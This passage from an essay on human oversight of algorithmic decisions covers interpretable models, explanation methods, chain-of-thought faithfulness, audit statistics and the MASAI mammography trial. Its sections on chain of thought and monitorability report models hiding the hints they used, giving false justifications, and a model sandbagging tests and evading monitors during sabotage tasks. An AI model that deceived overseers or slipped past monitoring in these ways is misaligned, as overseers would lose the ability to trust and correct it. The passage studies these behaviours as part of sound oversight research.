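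Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, blame some of this trust on the phrase "human in the loop". The metaphor suits a remote-controlled machine, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a human operator can be part of the loop. They argue that decision systems have no such return path. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to act. A company can therefore use the phrase to present someone who only receives information as someone in control. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They accept the word "loop" for systems that keep learning from human feedback, but that feedback is used to train the system, not to oversee it.

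Wilson and colleagues' argument is too sweeping for the bank. An analyst who gets the threshold raised after complaints closes a control loop over the process, though not over any single payment. They also overstate Green's conclusion when they attribute to him the view that there is no empirical evidence of improvement. He calls it an open empirical question whether better-designed oversight would help.

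Defenders of human review answer the charge of unearned trust by saying that institutions can describe the review honestly. A hospital can tell patients whether the doctor may change DocBot's diagnosis and how often she does. Removing her would not make the hospital more candid, since it could use a test certificate to give patients the same false reassurance. Green answers that honesty about review does not settle whether an agency should use the system at all. Even perfect reviewers would not fix a system that violates rights, and their success would make the system harder to oppose.

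Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify in writing any algorithm it wanted to use in high-stakes decisions before using it. He would ban some uses outright, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous tests. A trustworthy algorithm could make low-discretion decisions largely by itself, while an untrustworthy one would have no part in decisions that need much discretion. In intermediate cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

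If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to show by experiment that people could provide it, first with laypeople and then with the officials who would do the job. It would also need a plan to monitor the officials afterwards. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the justification and could reject it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already uses a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the city council's approval.

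Defenders can object that Green does not apply the same test to unaided human judgement, his usual default, although he acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants. His proposal is also hard to apply where outcomes are scarce. A bank could test its analysts within months, but an intelligence service could hardly establish that the brigade forecast is trustworthy, or that an analyst's review improves it. Green's rules would then leave the judgement to people alone and, read strictly, would rule out using the forecast even as a lead.

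## The case for systems that can explain themselves

Critics and defenders of human review mostly accept that the system is opaque and argue about whether people can cope with that. Another view is that organisations should make the system transparent. If the fraud software showed exactly how it reached each score, the bank could examine the method once, correct it and let it run, and its analysts would no longer need to approve each block. This view assumes that engineers can make the system's reasons visible and that people can then safely step back.

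### A score that anyone can recompute

Suppose the bank replaces its software with a points system. Every payment starts at 20. The system adds 35 if the payee is new and 25 if the hour is unusual for that customer, and it subtracts 10 if the customer is long-standing. A long-standing customer who pays a new payee at three in the morning scores 20 + 35 + 25 − 10 = 70. The threshold is 60, so the system raises an alert. At her usual hour the same payment would have scored 45 and raised no alert.

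This account is exact, because the sum is the whole computation. The analyst can redo it on paper, and she knows that nothing else in the file, such as the customer's district, affected the score. If she learns that the customer is on holiday in Japan, where it was the middle of the day, she can subtract the 25 points and see that the corrected score of 45 is below the threshold.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants models like this for all high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the subject. A common constraint is to keep the model small, since people can handle only about seven items at once. The model can still come from data. An algorithm searches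 for the set of rules that minimises this total:

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the penalty for each rule, so if λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are so many possible rule sets, but Rudin reports that an algorithm called CORELS found the best set for one problem in under a minute.

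To predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, the rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, the software in the Loomis case, which uses more than 130 factors. She adds that if people enter 1% of those factors incorrectly, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

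Rudin also describes an algorithm that produces point-based scores like the bank's, with a table that converts each total into a risk. In her example, a total of 2 means a 73.1% risk of another arrest within three years. The bank's score of 70 can't be converted into a risk until somebody counts how many payments with that score were fraudulent.

An analyst who reads a model can see its rules, but not whether they are good ones. The 25 points for an unusual hour may help catch thieves, or they may mostly flag nurses who have just changed shifts. Seeing the rule lets the analyst raise that question, but she needs the outcomes of past payments to answer it.

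### Approximating a model that nobody can read

Suppose a neural network gives the same payment a 70. The network passes the inputs through many layers of arithmetic, so there is no short sum to read. Attribution methods construct one afterwards by giving each input a share of the score. One method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the payment, has the network score them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. Another, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages those changes over every possible order.

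To show what such an average can hide, the table compares a made-up network's scores with those of the points system for four payments by a long-standing customer.

| Payment | Points system | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Known payee, usual hour | 10 | 10 |
| New payee, usual hour | 45 | 20 |
| Known payee, unusual hour | 35 | 10 |
| New payee, unusual hour | 70 | 70 |

Applied to the network, SHAP's rule starts from the known payee at the usual hour, which scores 10. If the new payee is counted first, it adds 10 and the unusual hour then adds 50. If the unusual hour is counted first, it adds nothing and the new payee then adds 60. The averages are 35 for the new payee and 25 for the hour, the same values as in the points system, even though the network's score hardly changes unless both signs are present.

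An analyst who learned of the holiday in Japan and took off 25 points would expect a score of 45, but the network would return 20. If the bank had lowered its threshold to 40, she would expect an alert that the network would not raise. SHAP's figures are correct as averages, but she would be wrong to read them as the network's rule. With a real network, they are usually also estimates. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so the software tries only a sample. To leave an input out, it often substitutes values from other payments, which can produce payments that no customer would make.

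An explanation can match a model's scores and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data she has studied, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions using race. This would wrongly suggest that the original model rated a person high-risk because he was black, when it never used race. She thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, made this mistake when it fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores and accused the software of depending on race.

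A better test is to change the input cited in the explanation and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The points system passes because removing the unusual hour gives exactly 45. The network's attribution fails when the analyst also reads it as the amount the output would change if the input were removed.

Rudin objects to explanations added after a model is built because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model, making the original unnecessary. This rules out a perfect summary of a complex model, but a partial explanation may still be true and useful. Rudin mentions a network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. She accepts that an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this.

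Counterfactual explanations are partial in this way. A counterfactual gives a minimal change to the input that would reverse the decision, for example "if you had made this payment at your usual hour, we would not have blocked it". The bank can verify this by running the altered payment through the network, so the statement can be exactly true of a model that nobody can read. It is also true of both systems in the table, so the analyst can't tell from it which one she is using. A known payee would also have prevented the alert, and whether that is a smaller change than a different hour depends on how the bank compares the two. Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person, and that a counterfactual doesn't help a decision-maker account for facts outside the database.

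A thief could use the same counterfactual to avoid detection by waiting until morning. Companies often defend secrecy by saying that it stops people from gaming the system. Rudin replies that a well-designed measure is safe to publish, because people can improve their score only by really improving, as when a borrower becomes more creditworthy. Her reply fails for fraud, because changing the time of a payment doesn't make it legitimate. But the bank can show the points to its analysts without showing them to its customers.

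### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Banks buy complex models because they expect them to catch more fraud, but she writes that when the data consist of meaningful quantities in a table, such as ages, amounts and hours, complex and simple methods often show no significant difference in performance once the data are properly prepared. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, with records going back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, which revealed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the records were produced.

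The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence for her view. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so three rules that match its accuracy may still be less accurate than the best complex model. She also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as interpretable ones, but there may be no method that predicts rearrest well. A 1% difference in accuracy can also matter. At a bank that handles a million payments a day, one more error per hundred payments would mean 10,000 more errors daily.

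The type of data matters most. Rudin's best evidence comes from tabular data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, where a readable model is also harder to define. But she argues that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. A short list of rules is not enough to process the images and messages behind the brigade forecast. A service could use an opaque model to count the fuel trucks and a readable one to combine the counts, but the analyst would then have to trust the counts.

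Rudin proposes two forms of regulation. Under the stronger one, nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, puts the burden of proof on the deployer and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. That burden is hard to meet because nobody can try every possible interpretable model. The weaker proposal only requires an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank could do this with last year's payments, by counting the frauds each system would have missed and the honest customers it would have blocked. It would then know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing the readable system.

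### What a chain of thought reveals

Language models appear to avoid this choice, since they can handle messy material and also write out their reasoning. A model writes its chain of thought piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next, so the written steps can be part of the computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, adds that reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer without directly supervising the steps before it. The steps may therefore contain information that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

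But that training doesn't require the steps to be complete or true. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024) describes an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which a model solved clinical cases from medical images. Its diagnoses were sometimes more accurate than physicians', but it often misread the image and gave flawed reasons for a correct diagnosis. A doctor who checked the reasoning might have rejected the right answer.

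Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by cutting it short or inserting an error and seeing whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that the answer often stays the same, and concludes that in those cases it did not depend on the written steps. That inference is reasonable, but the steps could still accurately describe work that the model can also do without writing it down.

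Another way is to plant a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe one version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeat the question, adding a sentence that says a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it.

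Anthropic ran a test of this kind in April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, they often gave false justifications for those answers. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

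Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint does not necessarily make an explanation unfaithful. A hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, and the steps can mention a hint that made no difference. Exame reports that, for some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava experimented on small models, but their objection is sound in principle.

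A model's chain of thought can list real steps in its reasoning but omit what prompted them. Suppose a language model recommends a block after reading a file in which a fraud analyst's colleague has written "looks like fraud", and its chain cites the new payee and the unusual hour. Those may be real steps in its reasoning, but the analyst still needs to know that the note prompted them. Otherwise she will count the recommendation as a second opinion when it partly repeats her colleague's. Even a faithful chain can be wrong, and *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test for judging individual chains, counts a chain as faithful if it truthfully represents flawed reasoning.

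### Why chains of thought are becoming less informative

Developers who monitor AI agents often need less than a full explanation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model's chain of thought can reveal a plan to cheat without explaining every answer. In March 2026 OpenAI still found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

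By September that had changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely released model, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. It found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking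 text.

One reason for the decline is that models can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, estimates that without a chain of thought Astra completes half of the tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly everything in the test set. The same forecasters had earlier expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra also reportedly uses recurrent depth, a design that, as Tech Brew explains, loops the model's internal state back through the model instead of spelling out each step. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

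Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue. They found that models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its chain. They call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, draw on the AI Security Institute's pre-release testing and report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to the company's summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

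A model's chain of thought can also mislead whoever reads it. In one British simulation that Exame describes, a monitoring model missed more violations when it received the full chain of thought along with the record of actions, although in other experiments the chain of thought helped.

A bank's fraud assistant has no instruction to hide anything, so the results on evasion apply to it only indirectly, but the growth of unwritten reasoning affects it directly. If a model can, without writing anything down, do work that would take a person many minutes, the three reasons it prints beside a recommendation may omit most of what led to it.

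### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers have therefore tried to read the computation itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) examines the long list of numbers that a language model keeps for each position in a text and updates layer by layer. For each layer, the paper's "Jacobian lens" measures how a small change in those numbers would affect the words the model produces, then or later, and averages the effect over 1,000 prompts. Applied to the model's state at one moment, the lens ranks the words that this state inclines the model to produce. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", although the model wrote neither word.

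They also tested whether these internal words affect the output. They asked the model to think of a sport and name it, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced the soccer component with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". They then divided the internal representation of each concept into the part the lens captures and the remainder. Swapping the captured part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, even though the captured part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a plausible chain of thought, because changing the supposed cause changed the answer.

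The lens can reveal things that a model's output doesn't show. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". But its readings are only words, mostly single ones, and in roughly the first third of the model's layers they are largely uninterpretable.

Another of their experiments suggests a more serious limit for anyone who wants to know what drove a decision. The model read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective, and it correctly supplied one. It used this property whether or not the researchers asked for the part of speech, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked. Similarly, a customer's district could influence a language model's fraud assessment without "district" appearing in the lens.

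*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar projection to follow the model's internal state at each written word, and trains a classifier to recognise where the chain of thought departs from that state. The paper reports that the method also works on other datasets and types of model. Such a tool could warn an analyst not to rely on a particular chain of thought, but she could not check the warning herself either.

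Methods that turn internal states into full sentences need more caution. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* examines one such method, whose developers judge each description by how well the original state can be reconstructed from it. A description can pass that test and still be inaccurate, just as a chain of thought can end in a correct answer without showing how the model reached it.

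### How far people could step back

With the points system, there is a good case for stepping back from individual decisions. Before using it, the bank can examine every rule, ask why an unusual hour should count for 25 points, and test the answer on past payments. One review covers every payment the rules will score, while an analyst who approves blocks one at a time covers 60 an hour. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory supervision, provided the bank can still revise the rules.

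The points system still has no information about the holiday in Japan. Similarly, Rudin notes that COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current crime is. Judges have to consider that themselves, and she suspects that many don't know it is left out. If they could read the model, they would see what is missing. Her argument for readable models assumes that a person will still combine the score with outside information. A bank that followed her argument could leave routine payments to the rules and have its analysts concentrate on customers whose circumstances the four numbers do not capture. It would need some way to find them, such as a text message asking the customer to confirm the payment. Only experiments can show whether the analysts would decide better with the points in front of them.

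The case is much weaker for neural networks and language models. Their explanations are partial, and an analyst usually can't tell from an explanation what it has omitted. She can use explanations to find errors, as with the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable", but a sensible-looking explanation is not a good reason to stop checking. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from Astra. It still wants to preserve the chain of thought for monitoring, but it also wants ways to audit its models that do not depend on what they write.

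## The case for testing and audit in place of case-by-case review

An organisation can also check a system without reading its reasoning, by comparing its outputs with what later proved true. Employers already judge people this way. A bank cannot see how a fraud analyst thinks, but after a year it can know how many of the transactions she blocked were legitimate.

The argument for treating software the same way depends on three conditions. The software's measured error rate must be acceptable compared with the alternatives, the bank must keep records that would show if the software got worse, and someone must have the power to stop it. If all three hold, the bank can let the software block payments immediately and move its analysts from in the loop to on the loop, even if nobody learns why a particular payment scored 92.

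Defenders of this view can also argue that testing makes better use of analysts' time. An analyst who approves blocks can improve the decisions on at most the 60 payments she examines in an hour. If she instead spends that hour on 60 payments chosen at random, including some that the software did not flag, she learns something about how it handles all payments, and the bank may be able to correct a fault that affects thousands of customers. Meanwhile, the customers whose blocks she would have examined lose her protection. This is a good exchange if the bank can undo a mistaken block, but not if the decision is irreversible.

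### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that patients improved.

London adds that good explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because their theory of breast cancer implied that removing as much tissue as possible would reduce the risk of recurrence. Clinical trials later disproved the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of beta-carotene developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not, and the researchers stopped it early. London concludes that when causes are only partly understood,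 careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible mechanism. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", a phrase that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) use to argue against his position in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*.

London would restrict each system to the tasks researchers have validated it for, test it on data from varied settings, compare it with ordinary care in trials, and audit it again as conditions change. He also limits his argument to fields where causal knowledge is incomplete. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand, so it is reasonable to expect an explanation from them.

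Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate system may not benefit patients, because the benefit depends on what clinicians do with its output. If doctors ignore or misread a black box that is right 95% of the time, their patients may do better with a readable system that is right 90% of the time. This is a good objection to testing software by itself on stored images, but a much weaker one to a trial that measures how patients fare when clinicians use the system, which London also wants.

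The comparison with drugs has other weaknesses. A vendor can replace a model overnight, whereas aspirin's active ingredient stays the same. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe several typical errors of machine learning. An image classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as non-medical information in the training images, and fail on images without it. A model that learned the symptoms of early Covid-19 cases may miss later ones if the disease changes. People can also tamper with a system's inputs to deceive it. Ratti and Zuchowski still find the comparison useful for suggesting research strategies, but doubt it proves that a drug-style trial will establish an AI system's reliability.

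Some decisions also require more than a reliable answer. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) imagines a system that recommends removing both of a patient's breasts. The doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts that this treatment will work better than the others, so they can't properly weigh the recommendation against what matters to her. Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. Validation alone is more likely to be enough for deciding how many radiologists should read a scan, because the patient's values hardly affect the answer.

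### The Swedish mammography trial

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists (The ASCO Post, *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*).

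The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Under the trial's protocol, AI support counted as no worse if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The evidence does not establish the headline claim of a 12% cut, since the same interval is compatible with an 18% increase.

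AI-supported screening found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, but finding them still raises the percentage found. The interval cancer rate is therefore a more cautious measure of whether screening missed something important.

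MASAI is good evidence that a health service can safely cut human reading by almost half based on measured results. It also partly answers Hatherley and colleagues, because the researchers measured the outcome of the whole arrangement, including how the radiologists responded to the scores and highlights. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and so remained in the loop, in Baum and Laux's terms. The trial therefore supports removing most second readings but gives no direct evidence about removing the first.

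### Reasons that people cannot give

People who demand that machines explain themselves often assume that human decision-makers can do so, which Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) call a double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. A judge may decide what would be fair and then search the precedents for a justification. Nobody asks to examine the brain processes behind a judge's decision, even though psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards.

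Zerilli and colleagues want software to provide the kind of reasons people give, such as which factors counted most or what change would have reversed the decision. They fear that a stricter rule would keep opaque but accurate systems out of the fields that could gain most from them. They argue for equal standards for people and software, and they support a legal right to an explanation. For high-stakes decisions, they want "performance-based" auditing, meaning regular checks of how well the decision-maker, human or machine, does the work.

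One answer is that a person's reasons can be useful even if they did not cause her decision, because other people can check them. If an analyst clears a payment because the customer is on holiday in Japan, her manager can ring the customer to check, whether or not the analyst began with a hunch. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining how someone reached a judgement from justifying it. Zerilli and colleagues show that people are poor at explaining how they reached their judgements, but institutions mostly need justifications. Software that gives only a score, such as 92, does not meet that need, but it could if it displayed checkable evidence beside each score.

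In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people but denies that its hidden processes are equally safe. Human minds developed slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much alike and people know roughly what to expect from one another. AI systems have different data, designs and goals, and they change quickly. Hill worries that they will discriminate in new ways as well as repeat familiar human prejudices, and he concludes that they should be more transparent than people. His premise also supports testing them more widely, especially for mistakes that people don't usually make. An organisation can do this even when it can't make a system transparent.

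Machines can also make the same mistake in many places at once. Suppose that three banks each wrongly refuse 1% of honest applicants for an account. If their analysts err independently, all three refuse only one honest applicant in a million. If the banks buy the same model and give it the same data, all three refuse the same one in 100. Each bank's measured error rate is still 1%, so no bank can discover the problem by auditing its own decisions.

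Zerilli and colleagues consider the objection that one algorithm can rule over millions of people. They reply that a supreme court does too, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. This is a fair reply about the number of people affected, but it doesn't address the problem that banks using the same model can make the same errors. A court publishes its ruling, so people can see that one decision governs all their cases, but an applicant refused by three of these banks sees three apparently independent judgements. To protect her, a regulator would have to compare decisions across banks, or the banks would have to offer an appeal that doesn't rely on the same model.

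### What an audit needs

A bank that relies on testing has to keep a record of each decision, as some laws now also require. Darapaneni and colleagues call the complete chain "decision–action lineage", and they want a separate entry whenever one AI agent hands work to another. An auditor of the fraud software needs each link in that chain for a different reason:

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
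|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood at the time | To rerun the decision after the customer's file has changed |
| Model version and threshold | To avoid mixing the results of different systems |
| Output | To compare the score with the outcome |
| The person's action and its timing | To see whether people corrected errors or introduced them |
| What eventually proved true | To count the errors |

It is easy to overlook which version of an AI product a study tested. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the MASAI trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital that installs a later version has evidence about the earlier one, and has to check from its own records that the results still hold.

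Whether a payment was actually fraudulent is usually the hardest thing to establish. Fraud that the software missed may go unnoticed, and the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. The bank therefore has to investigate a random sample of the payments it let through and contact a random sample of the customers it blocked. Complaints can't replace these samples, because some customers never complain. The analyst's verdicts can't replace them either. If she tends to accept the software's flags, an audit that treats her approvals as correct will find few errors even if the software makes many.

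An action can also change the outcome that the auditor later records. London discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that took it as a reason to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers who reported the case preferred a less accurate model whose handling of asthma they could see and adjust. London instead concludes that a hospital should use a system only for the question its data can answer. His advice is sound, but to follow it the hospital has to notice when it is asking a question the data cannot answer. Readable models can help it notice, as can an audit that records each patient's treatment along with the outcome.

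Auditors also need to check error rates by subgroup, since a low overall rate can hide a high one among a small group of customers. And because customers and fraudsters change, the bank needs alarms for drift, a gradual or sudden departure from the conditions of the test. It can compare each week's inputs, scores and number of flags with those of the test period, and decide beforehand how large a difference will trigger an investigation. These alarms are quick, but they miss a new type of fraud that leaves the totals unchanged. The bank can detect such fraud only from confirmed outcomes, which arrive late. If it handles a million payments a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 21,000 errors during a three-week wait for outcomes.

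The bank cannot rely on the software to recognise that conditions have changed. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns against assuming that systems will stay within the conditions their designers expected, or will hand over to a person in unusual cases. The same warning applies to arrangements that send only uncertain cases to people. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output takes effect, whereas an audit helps only later customers.

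Someone must therefore have the authority to stop the software, and the bank needs a substitute, such as the previous version, a simpler set of rules or a team of analysts. If the bank has dismissed its analysts, or they have lost their skills as Bainbridge feared, its managers will hesitate to stop the software even when an alarm is clearly justified.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose auditors check n random payments and find no serious errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, since they may have been lucky. If the rate is p, and each payment is independent of the others, the chance that all n are free of serious errors is

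(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, statisticians often set the chance of drawing such a sample at 5% and solve for the rate, p. When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, where n is the sample size, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The auditors can then state with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

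If testers find no serious errors in 3,000 cases, they can claim a serious-error rate under 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were that high, a sample of 3,000 would contain no serious errors only about 5% of the time. To claim a rate under 1 in a million, they need three million cases without a serious error. A single serious error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so with one error in 3,000 cases they can claim only a rate under about 1 in 630.

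The rule also shows why auditors must check subgroups separately. If 2% of the bank's customers are over 80, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Sixty clean cases support only the claim that the error rate is below 3/60, or 5%. The software could make a serious error in nearly one in 20 of these customers' payments while its overall rate stayed near 1 in 1,000. To make the 1-in-1,000 claim for customers over 80, the auditors need 3,000 clean cases from that group.

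Test results predict later performance only under certain assumptions. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who says the theory behind algorithmic prediction makes one assumption about the data, that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. For the bank, this means next month's payments must resemble the ones it sampled, and the software must not change. A fraudster who looks for the software's weak points breaks Breiman's assumption on purpose.

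Sampled payments are not independent when errors come in clusters. Suppose the auditors take 100 payments from each of 30 days, and the software fails only on days when a data feed breaks. They have 3,000 payments but only 30 independent observations of the feed, so if it worked on all 30 days, they can conclude only that it breaks on fewer than about 10% of days.

The auditors must also recognise every serious error they see. If they notice only half, the upper limit on the error rate doubles, and 3,000 apparently clean cases support only a rate under 1 in 500. They must also report every test, because a vendor that tries 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, has about a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 3,000-case test without an error.

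At 60 payments an hour, one analyst can check 3,000 payments in 50 hours. Checking three million would take her 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. She would need that many to rule out a serious error rate of one in a million, which at a million payments a day means one serious error daily. An intelligence service that makes 100 comparable forecasts a year needs 30 years to collect even 3,000, and both the system and the world will change in that time. The operators of a missile-warning system would need more than 8,000 years without a false alarm to show that it gives one on fewer than one day in a million.

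Catastrophic errors also tend to arise in conditions that ordinary samples rarely include. In Petrov's case, the satellite registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles. The EDPS cites a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Engineers should search for such conditions deliberately, because they can repair each failure they find. But a search that finds no failures doesn't yield an error rate, because the engineers didn't choose the cases at random.

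The same arithmetic applies to people. Nobody tested Petrov on three million alarms, so the limits of testing do not by themselves show that a person would be safer. A better reason to add a person is that a disaster would then require two failures. If the software makes a serious error in 1 case in 1,000 and a reviewer misses 1 in 10 of those errors, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000. For a combined rate of 1 in a million, the reviewer could miss only 1 in 1,000. The calculation depends on her miss rate for the software's serious errors, which may be much higher than her miss rate for ordinary cases if the same evidence misleads both her and the software.

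## Whether reviewers catch mistakes, and whether explanations help them

As the DocBot example showed, a reviewer lowers the error rate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. For yes/no decisions, a short formula gives the result for any system and reviewer.

Let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of its right outputs that she overrides. With only two possible answers, an override always turns a wrong output into a right one, or a right output into a wrong one. The errors that remain are the wrong outputs she accepted and the right ones she overturned:

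final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a system is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction d of its wrong outputs but mistakenly overrides a fraction f of its right ones. Review then removes e × d errors per case and adds (1 − e) × f, so it helps only if d/f exceeds (1 − e)/e. The ratio d/f measures how well the reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. A reviewer who overrides at random has a ratio of 1, and can improve only a system that is wrong more than half the time.

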